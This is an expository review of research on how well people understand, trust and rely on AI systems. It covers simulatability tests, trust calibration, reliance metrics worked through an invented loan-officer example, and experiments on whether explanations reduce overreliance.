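In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. Half of the edits left the model's output unchanged.

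Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5, each with a margin of error of about 9. No other improvement was distinguishable from zero, and students who saw the combined explanation for incomes gained 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, so about one would have looked like a success by chance even if no method worked. But the margins are wide enough to hide real benefits, so the other three methods may still be useful.

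One of the failures shows why an accurate explanation may not help. The model rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, but rated it negative after an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's explanation of the original output was the single word "bittersweet". That described what the model does when the word is present, but the question was what it does when the word is absent. Only 7 of the 13 responses given after explanations of various kinds were right. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods must distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary.

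Both tests can miss gaps in a user's understanding. The operator who believes the system can answer "I don't know" would predict every output correctly on a forward test that contained only tanks, trucks, buses and launchers, but would be wrong about a harvester. Hase and Bansal's forward test also measured memory, since students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. Counterfactual tests cover only small changes to a known case, so an analyst might learn how cropping an image affects the output but not how snow does. The changes can also be unrealistic. Many of Hase and Bansal's edited reviews contained word choices that no reviewer would make, although they defend using them because the model will still produce an output for such inputs.

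### Naming failures and explaining the system back

A tester can also ask users whether they can imagine circumstances that would lead the system to errors, wrong answers or bad decisions, as Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. This is the only common measure that directly tests whether users know the system's limits. Users can guess, since "bad weather" is a safe answer for almost any camera system, so the tester has to check the answers against records of real failures. A user may also name the right condition but fail to recognise it on the screen.

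In a teach-back task, users explain the system in their own words. Hoffman and colleagues propose scoring the result by the share of concepts and links in an expert's explanation that the user also mentions. Their sample explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, such as the car's speed, and seven kinds of link between them. This scoring favours people who know the mechanism and its vocabulary. An analyst who said only "recheck anything near trees after snow" would get a low mark, even though they might catch most of the errors by following that rule.

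These tasks belong to a larger framework that Hoffman and Mueller developed with Gary Klein and Jordan Litman during DARPA's explainable AI programme. It separates several things that evaluators often merge:

- the goodness of an explanation, which independent researchers judge with a checklist
- the user's satisfaction with it, measured on a rating scale
- the user's mental model
- the user's curiosity, since people who want to know something look for explanations
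- the user's trust and reliance
- the performance of the person and the system together

The framework's central hypothesis is that good, satisfying explanations produce good mental models, which produce appropriate trust and better performance. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the published version, acknowledges that this chain is deficient as a psychological model. It also notes that a person may report being satisfied with an explanation while their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

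The satisfaction scale is quick to use, but it is not a substitute for the other measures. Hoffman and colleagues, who created it, tested it by asking eight volunteers to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how phones find directions. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a difference they call only marginally significant. Because the bad explanations were sparse and included false statements, the trial suggests that people notice crude defects, but it can't show that satisfied users predict a system better. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, users rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did", and the ratings did not reliably indicate who would predict correctly. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

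The objective measures can also give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict it better, and another in which operators of a simulated industrial process performed well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They recommend using more than one measure and adding a confidence rating and a written reason to every prediction. The reasons help to identify lucky guesses. The confidence ratings cover the half of comprehension that accuracy does not measure. For example, an analyst who correctly predicts 70% of outputs and is unsure about the rest understands the classifier's limits better than one who correctly predicts 75% and is sure of everything.

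### Results from DARPA's programme

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, roughly 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example on crowdsourcing websites. Turek summarised the findings in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from 2021, when the programme was ending. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Measures could also change over time, so a single test after an hour's training may not predict how well someone understands the system a month later.

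The slides give no effect sizes for these conclusions. DARPA originally planned to test its teams on shared problems but decided that a variety of problems would be more valuable. The results therefore come from different tasks, systems and users, which makes them better for deciding what to test than for estimating how much an explanation will help.

One study of radiologists distinguishes comprehension of an AI system from expertise in its subject. An algorithm looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and explained its output by showing similar images from its training data. Turek reports that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer more effectively than the condition itself. They evidently formed expectations about the software separate from their own diagnoses, which a user must do to notice a likely error.

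How people receive an explanation also seems to matter. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, a retrospective by one of the teams, reports that showing a fixed explanation beside each answer had limited benefits, for instance when teaching people to identify bird species. Many of the programme's teams got better results when users could interact with the explanations. Changing an input and watching the output is in effect practice for a counterfactual test.

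### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices and natural phenomena, then to write explanations or apply what they knew. When people rated themselves again, their ratings fell. The effect is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or the plots of films.

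Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. People mistake knowing the names of a thing's parts for knowing how they work together. They overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They can easily tell whether they know a fact such as the capital of France, but they struggle to tell what a complete explanation would contain. Most people also rarely practise explaining how things work.

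Explanations of AI could easily encourage the same mistake. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 40 people on supervised video calls and 107 online. Participants played private lenders who saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk of default. The model was a random forest, which took a vote among 100 decision trees using seven facts about each borrower. The explanations used SHAP, a feature-attribution method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average risk, here 32%, among the facts. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

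The online participants first studied the predictions without explanations and rated their understanding at an average of 4.33 out of 7. After exploring the explanations, they rated it at 4.75. They then wrote an account of how the model behaved and answered eight prediction questions, and their ratings barely changed. After they saw their results, the average dropped to 3.64, below their initial rating. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, while random guessing would have averaged 1.86. The supervised participants spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations but did only slightly better, averaging 2.85 correct answers.

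The participants had learned something, but much less than they believed. SHAP scores each fact separately for each applicant, so the display doesn't show how facts combine. Having three dependents might lower the risk for one applicant and make almost no difference for another. Someone who reads sixteen rows of colored cells and concludes that "dependents lower the risk" has generalized from a few individual cases to a rule the model doesn't follow.

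The experiment is limited as a demonstration of this particular illusion because anyone might lower a self-rating after a poor test result, and Chromik and colleagues didn't test factual knowledge for comparison, as the original research had. The online participants were also fairly confident before they saw any explanations. Among supervised participants, writing an explanation was enough to lower the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. But online, only the test results made a significant difference, and users who never get feedback on the job miss this correction.

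Explanations that users find easiest may also mislead them most. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people separately on what an explanation stated and on what it left unspecified. People understood the stated information well and the unspecified information badly in the formats they found easiest. For example, a chart of feature importance may show that income matters most to a credit model without showing whether more income always helps, but a reader may well assume that it does.

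### Language models that explain themselves

The newer studies examine explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of 50 yes/no questions. Each question was altered in seven ways. One alteration changed "a car" to "a sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun it. Participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer to it and the altered question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

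People predicted the model more accurately with its explanations than without them, and the reasons they wrote for their predictions support this finding. Earlier research had suggested that such explanations may not reflect what drove the model's answer, but they can apparently still help people predict the model. The model is several generations old and the questions were general-knowledge puzzles, so results may differ for current models and professional work.

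Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions in place of people. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The stronger model already predicted fairly well without explanations, so it had less room to improve. Step-by-step reasoning helped no more than a justification written after the answer. Since the measured benefit depends heavily on who is predicting, a buyer can't use a supplier's automated tests to determine how much an explanation will help its own staff. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that the predicting model in such tests can also bypass the explanation. It may work out the answer from the question alone, as another language model would, in which case its success isn't evidence of what a human reader would learn.

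### Models that change and models that do many things

The results of all these tests hold only while the system stays the same. Suppose that the old and new versions of a classifier are each right 90% of the time but fail on entirely different images. The accuracy on the data sheet hasn't changed, but 20% of the outputs have, and every exception that the analyst had learned is out of date. An analyst who knew the old version well may be worse off than a newcomer, because the analyst has habits to unlearn.

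Users can't be relied on to notice such changes. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed constant. In the first, people reviewing a program that located objects in images thought it was getting worse. In the other two, people reviewing a program that sorted texts by topic thought it was getting better. Some participants in the image experiment believed that the system was updating in response to their feedback, but this made no significant difference to how accurate they thought it was. A user's impression is therefore poor evidence of whether an update has altered a system.

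If a system changes every few weeks, any claim that a user comprehends it has to specify a version and a date. Somebody other than the user has to measure what changed. A supplier could run the old and new versions on the same images and show analysts the cases where the outputs differ. A short prediction test on those cases would then show whether the analysts understand the new version.

Comprehension of a general-purpose model also needs a narrower definition, because a user who can predict how the model handles one task may not be able to predict how it handles another. A loan officer might use one language model to summarise application files, check a borrower's arithmetic and draft refusal letters. The officer should be able to predict whether a summary will mention a missing payslip, or whether a letter may cite a bank policy that doesn't exist. Nobody could predict the exact wording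 of a summary, and the officer doesn't need to. Seeing weeks of good summaries does little to help the officer predict what the letters will get wrong.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* summarises a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues, which found that explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour more in tasks that depend on skill than in tasks that depend on knowledge. This is probably because a method carries over to the next problem. If an explanation shows how the model calculated a debt ratio, the officer can expect the same steps for the next borrower, but a correct statement about one lending rule doesn't show which other rules the model will state correctly. For a task that nobody has checked, the officer's most accurate prediction may be that the output could be wrong in ways nobody at the bank has seen.

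## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Researchers measure trust and behaviour separately from comprehension because knowing a system's limits doesn't determine how a person uses its outputs. A loan officer can know exactly which applicants a credit score is unreliable for and still follow every recommendation, because the queue is long or a manager questions every override.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour, such as the officer acting on the score. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it deserves trust. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for defence testers, stresses that trustworthiness varies with the user's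 goals, the environment and the level of risk. For example, a vehicle classifier can be trustworthy on a dry road in summer but not in a snowy wood.

Trust in a system and reliance on it are different, and either can occur without the other. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, which shapes intentions, which lead to behaviour, but other factors intervene along the way. An analyst who trusts a tool may have no time to start it, while one who distrusts it may accept its labels because he still has 300 images to clear. Self-confidence also matters, since operators who are sure of themselves and doubt the automation tend to do the work by hand.

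### Why more trust is the wrong target

In 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that operators "must come to trust the outputs of AI systems". A supplier who took this literally would have the wrong aim whenever the outputs don't deserve trust. If an analyst working alone labels 75 of 100 winter vehicles correctly and the classifier labels 60 correctly, persuading the analyst to accept every label from the classifier would reduce the number of correct answers by 15.

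Trust is also easy to raise without improving the system. Lee and See review studies in which people trusted an interface more when it had cool colours and a balanced layout, and one in which pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. If a contract rewards high trust ratings, a supplier can earn the reward just by making the screen look better.

A system's good record can lead people to trust it too much. In the 2003 Iraq war, the American Patriot missile-defence system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to Razin and Alexander, the Patriot operators had time to see that the aircraft were not missiles and to stop both engagements. One of many contributing causes was that their training had taught them to trust the system rather than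 question it when it reported something unusual. Its success against missiles was poor evidence of how it would perform around friendly aircraft, which flew tens of thousands of sorties in that war, many with features absent from the Army's tests.

Too little trust is also a problem. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who lost much of the potential benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them. They advise designing "for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, whose users can judge how far to trust it. The two can conflict, because the best-performing algorithm may be very hard to understand. A bank might make better decisions with a slightly less accurate score if its officers could tell when to overrule it, though Lee and See present this trade-off as a question for research.

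### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. A confidence score can be well calibrated while users' trust is not, because users may ignore the score.

Trust that matches a system's average accuracy can still be too high or too low in particular conditions. Suppose the vehicle classifier labels 95% of images correctly on dry roads and 65% in snowy woods, and half of the images come from each. An analyst who expects 80% everywhere is right on average but trusts the classifier too much in the woods and too little on the roads. This analyst's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the precision with which trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who expects 82% on the roads and 78% in the woods has a little resolution, but not enough to be much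 use.

Trust can also be more or less specific. With high functional specificity, an analyst might trust the classifier to find vehicles but not to name them. With high temporal specificity, the analyst's trust would fall when snow arrived and recover when it melted. Lee and See cite laboratory studies in which a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Razin and Alexander warn of the opposite, a "contagion" in which one failure lowers trust in unrelated parts of a system. The difference may be due to what operators can see, since Lee and See report that specificity depends on the information presented to them.

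Trust can stay calibrated without falling after every error. In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. For example, an analyst who knows that dark tree trunks in snow cause false detections has no reason to stop using the classifier on roads.

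*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adds a condition about where trust comes from. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) summarises the idea. The review notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, a loan officer might expect a score to be right 80% of the time because the supplier is famous, and the score might happen to be that accurate. If an update then reduced its accuracy to 65%, the officer would still expect 80%, because the expectation never depended on performance. A tester could check for this by giving officers a deliberately worse version in a trial and seeing whether their trust falls.

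A related idea is contractual trust, the belief that a system will uphold an explicit contract. The contract specifies what the user trusts the system to do, such as label vehicles correctly in daylight. The belief can still be false, and Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a user's beliefs may be unrelated to the system's actual trustworthiness.

### When to switch and when to hold firm

To measure reliance, a tester needs to know what the user would have done without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. They calculate two ratios:

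relative AI reliance = times the user switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the user keeps a correct answer ÷ cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Cases where the user and the AI agree from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or kept the same opinion.

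In an invented example, a bank gives a loan officer 100 old applications and asks whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. The officer's first answers are right in 70 cases and the software's in 80. The bank runs the test with and without explanations of the software's answers.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Final answers right, without explanations | Final answers right, with explanations |
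|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the software | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| Only the officer | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 80 |

The example assumes that there are only two possible answers, so when the officer and the software are both wrong, they agree. It also assumes that the officer never abandons an answer that the software confirms, and that all errors are equally serious. It assumes that the first answers are the same in both conditions, which a real test could only approximate, for instance by randomly assigning officers to two groups.

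With explanations, relative AI reliance rises from 50% (12 of 24) to 83% (20 of 24), while relative self-reliance falls from 71% (10 of 14) to 29% (4 of 14). The officer gives up a correct answer for the software's wrong one 10 times instead of 4. A bank that counted only final answers would see two more correct ones and might conclude that the explanations had helped the officer judge the advice. But the officer switched 14 more times, with 8 improvements and 6 mistakes. Without explanations, the officer kept their own answer in 22 cases, and the software was right in 12 of them. Switching in 14 of those 22 at random would produce between 7 and 8 improvements on average, so the officer did hardly better than chance.

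The same combination can also occur in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

The officer could score at most 94 by choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong in the remaining 6 cases. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Without explanations, the officer fails this test by scoring 78 against the software's 80. With explanations, the officer still fails because the score only ties the software's 80, so the bank would have done equally well by following the software automatically.

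Unequal costs could reverse the small gain. With explanations, the officer misses 8 fewer chances to correct a mistake but accepts 6 more bad recommendations. The bank is worse off with explanations if accepting a bad recommendation costs, on average, over a third more than missing a correction. That could easily happen if the software's errors were mostly recommending loans that defaulted and the officer's were mostly refusing good borrowers.

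The two-step procedure may also lead people to give the advice less weight because they have already committed to an answer, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. A loan officer who sees the score as soon as they open the file has not yet committed to an answer, so the procedure may underestimate overreliance in the workplace.

The ratios can also reveal effects of the system itself. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever with the help of software. One version was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The second version disrupted people's ability to adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice.

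### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

An officer who performs poorly may be accepting too many AI recommendations, too few, or the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems by comparing a real person with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same choices. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person follows the AI.

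In the loan example there are 38 disagreements, and the software is right in 24 of them. The ideal decision-maker would therefore side with the software 63% of the time. The officer sides with it 16 times without explanations (42%) and 30 times with them (79%), going from relying too little to relying too much.

The next step is to calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do with the officer's reliance level. With only 16 acceptances, all 16 would be cases where the software was right, for a total of 86 correct answers (56 + 16 + 14). With 30, the ideal decision-maker would have to accept all 24 good recommendations and 6 bad ones, for a total of 88 (56 + 24 + 8). Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two parts:

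reliance loss = best possible score − best score at the person's reliance level

discrimination loss = best score at the person's reliance level − actual score

Reliance loss falls from 8 (94 − 86) to 6 (94 − 88), while discrimination loss stays at 8 (86 − 78 and 88 − 80). The explanations changed how often the officer accepted advice, but the officer got no better at choosing which advice to accept. To compare different tasks, Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between the best possible score and the score of the better party alone, which is 14 points here.

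The two losses call for different remedies. An officer who relies too little on the software may only need to know how accurate it is overall. An officer who struggles to tell right recommendations from wrong ones needs information about which are likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations could show how the AI's recommendations relate to the true answers, not only how the AI reaches them.

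The result depends heavily on the figure of 94, which assumes that each file contains some sign of whether the officer or the software is right. If the software's errors were random and the files contained no sign of them, the ideal decision-maker would follow the software every time and score 80, and the officer would add nothing. The true maximum score is somewhere between 80 and 94. Guo and colleagues estimate upper and lower limits for it. They calculate the lower limit by grouping similar cases so that the ideal decision-maker can't memorise the answers.

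Guo and colleagues also reanalysed published experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting the human, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether people and AI can do better together. In another, people answered questions from the American law-school admission test, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that overreliance kept explanations from helping. In the reanalysis, people did accept more advice than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so reducing overreliance in general would have achieved almost nothing.

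### Asking people and watching them

Trust is usually measured with surveys. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed scales for trust in automation, robots and computers, and warn that their quality varies widely. Some scales give a single score for how much a person trusts a system, while others divide trust into factors, which helps to show why. Short surveys are suited to repeated use during a task, and long ones to use before and after it.

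The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), published by Wojton and colleagues in 2020, is one of the shorter trust scales with several factors. Users rate their agreement with nine statements, some about how well they understand the system and some about how well it performs. Separate scores for the two would let a tester identify users who think the system performs well but don't think they understand it, which a single trust score could not do. Both scores are based on users' opinions, however, so an operator who wrongly believes that a classifier can answer "I don't know" may sincerely claim to understand it well.

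Survey scores also can't be compared directly with accuracy. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was right on half of them, then rated their trust in it at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. That rating doesn't show whether they trusted the AI too much. A tester can avoid this problem by asking users how many of the next 100 winter labels they expect to be correct, or by checking whether their ratings rise and fall with the system's performance.

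In that experiment, people with higher trust switched to correct advice more often but also abandoned correct answers more often. Both effects were small, but they would be expected if trust makes people accept more advice, whether or not it is correct. Relative AI reliance rose from 30% without explanations to 39% with them, but trust ratings were almost identical (4.45 and 4.40), so a survey alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

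Other studies find a loose connection between ratings and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Lee and See cite a stranger result from a study of complacency. People who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of automation failures, while others detected only 18.7%.

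Behaviour alone can also be a misleading measure of trust. Two analysts may both accept 95% of a classifier's labels, one because they are confident in it and the other because they have too many images to check. Training might help the first analyst, but the second needs fewer images. Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioural measures, and physiological ones where possible, to find out whether people consciously trust a system and whether they act as if they do.

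### How the choice of measure changes the result

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, in which following wrong advice is always overreliance, whatever the user thought at first. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a "dominance" view, which concerns whether technology sways people for better or worse. A person who switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one shows appropriate reliance in the traditional view, but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

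Even "appropriate reliance" can mean different things. In the traditional view, every correct final answer in a two-answer task counts as appropriate reliance, so the loan officer's score would rise from 78% to 80%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, but finds no evidence that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

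Overreliance varies even more. The loan officer's answers give three very different rates, depending on which cases the tester counts:

| Definition of overreliance | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of all wrong advice | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Right answers abandoned for wrong advice, as a share of cases where only the officer was right | 4 of 14 (29%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
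| Right answers abandoned for wrong advice, as a share of all disagreements | 4 of 38 (11%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |

The first definition includes the six cases in which the officer and the software made the same mistake. This is reasonable if the bank cares only about how much wrong advice gets through, but less reasonable as a measure of the software's influence, because the officer would have made those mistakes anyway. The third definition, which Raees and Papangelis give in their appendix, produces a low rate partly because it also counts disagreements in which the software was right, so overreliance was impossible.

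Differences between the experiments make comparison even harder. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Most measured reliance on the AI in isolated decisions, so their results are little help in understanding how reliance develops over months of use.

A contract that specified only "overreliance below 30%" would therefore be open to dispute, because the loan officer, when given explanations, would pass under the third definition, at 26%, and fail badly under the other two.

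## What explanations do to reliance

Once a buyer has chosen a measure of reliance, an experiment can test whether explanations improve it. Usually, one group sees the AI's answers and another sees the same answers with explanations. If explanations help people judge advice, the second group will accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. In many experiments, however, explanations have led people to accept more of both, or have made no measurable difference. In a few tasks explanations do reduce overreliance, and what those tasks have in common suggests when an explanation is worth paying for.

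### Seeing the model's workings

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people over four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a simple weighted sum that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. Some people could see these amounts, while others saw only the final price. The model used two features for some people and eight for others. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the screen presented the model.

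The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. They practised estimating the prices of ten New York apartments, learning the real price each time, and then estimated twelve more. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model best predicted its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's price estimates, even though the model's estimates were better than their own.

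The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it counted bathrooms without comparing them with bedrooms. People who could see the model's workings could see the cause of the error, yet they corrected it less than people who saw only the price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results. A user can therefore pass a prediction test and still be worse at catching a serious mistake.

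The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they added a note to some screens pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the gap between the groups nearly disappeared. The evidence about mistakes comes from just two unusual apartments at the end of each test, so we can't infer much from it about how often transparency does harm. But it does show that warning people about an unusual case can help them more than explaining the model.

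### When people and AI are equally accurate

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in them was clearly better than the people it advised. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time on their own and about 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In a task like that, anything that makes people defer to the AI improves their accuracy, even an explanation with no content, and leaving the decision to the AI would improve accuracy further.

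Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, which the AI got right 84% of the time, and others answered law-school admission questions, which it got right 65% of the time. In each task, one group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, or words that supported each of the two possible answers. An algorithm chose some of the highlights and a person chose others. For the law questions, the explanations were short arguments written by a person. Workers learned after each question whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for beating the AI.

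On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence score raised their accuracy to 89%, higher than people or the AI achieved alone. When highlighted words were added, accuracy was 88%. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence score in any of the three tasks. In the beer and law tasks, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

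In the book reviews, by contrast, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided. Another version highlighted words for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their final scores didn't improve significantly, since a person can doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

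Explanations written or chosen by a person did no better than the algorithm's, so poor software can't be the only problem. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw highlights chosen by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. Because the comparison group already had that score, the experiment shows that explanations add little to a confidence score, but not whether they add anything to an answer shown without one.

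### Making people think first

If people accept advice because they haven't thought about it, an interface could make them think. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this by asking crowd workers to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs and explained its suggested substitutes by their flavour and carbohydrate content.

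Some workers saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The analysis covered 199 people and grouped the last three arrangements as forced reflection.

| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Explanation at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
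| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection helped people catch the AI's mistakes. But their overall score barely changed, so their accuracy must have fallen by about five percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On the questions it got wrong, they still did far worse than people who had never seen its advice. On the stricter measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best substitute, the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was too small to distinguish from chance.

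Every group that received AI advice also received explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations themselves helped, but they show that explanations give people little protection when the AI is wrong.

### A path through a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, doubted that people accept bad advice out of mere habit. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking it against the benefit. In simplified form, a person checks when

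chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting it > effort of checking

On this view, an explanation helps only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Five studies tested this with 731 crowd workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the line crossed a wall.

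The first study, with 340 people, used mazes of three sizes. On the small and medium mazes, people with the line accepted wrong exits about as often as people without it. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, the line reduced overreliance, and in a further analysis it also raised accuracy. Following a line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less time than solving a large maze unaided.

The other studies changed one part of the calculation at a time. Written directions ("left, left, up") contained the same information as the line but took more work to follow, and they did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. People accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in the group accepted a wrong exit. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value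 on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

Two of the first study's predictions failed. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the line's effect on the largest mazes to depend on how much a person likes demanding mental work, but found no evidence that it did. They also expected the line to help on medium mazes, and when that prediction failed, they suggested that these mazes weren't hard enough. They may be right, but without a separate measure of effort, almost any result could fit the theory this way. The mazes also gave explanations an unusual advantage. A line through a wall proves the suggested route is wrong, while a heat map over a vehicle looks much the same whether or not the label is right.

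### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give both less attention.

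An average near zero can hide explanations that help in some tasks and harm in others, and the results varied enormously. The analysis also compares conditions that differ in many ways besides explanation, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to see explanations or not. Still, if explanations brought large benefits in most settings, the analysis should have shown some sign of them. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) similarly found that feature-based or rule-based explanations often don't improve decisions beyond what the AI's predictions achieve.

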